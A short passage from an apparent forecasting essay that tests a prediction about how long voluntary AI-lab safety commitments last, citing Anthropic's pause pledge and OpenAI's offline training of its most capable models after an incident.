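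The nearest precedent for the fifth prediction is Anthropic's pause pledge, which lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. That is nearly two and a half years, slightly too long to fit the prediction, and the pledge was not a response to a scandal. OpenAI's offline training is a better test because it burdens the company every day and directly followed an incident. If OpenAI reconnects its most capable models to the internet before October 2028 without better protection, the prediction will look right. If a California judge orders OpenAI to keep its test environments secure, the measure will no longer be voluntary and the prediction won't apply.
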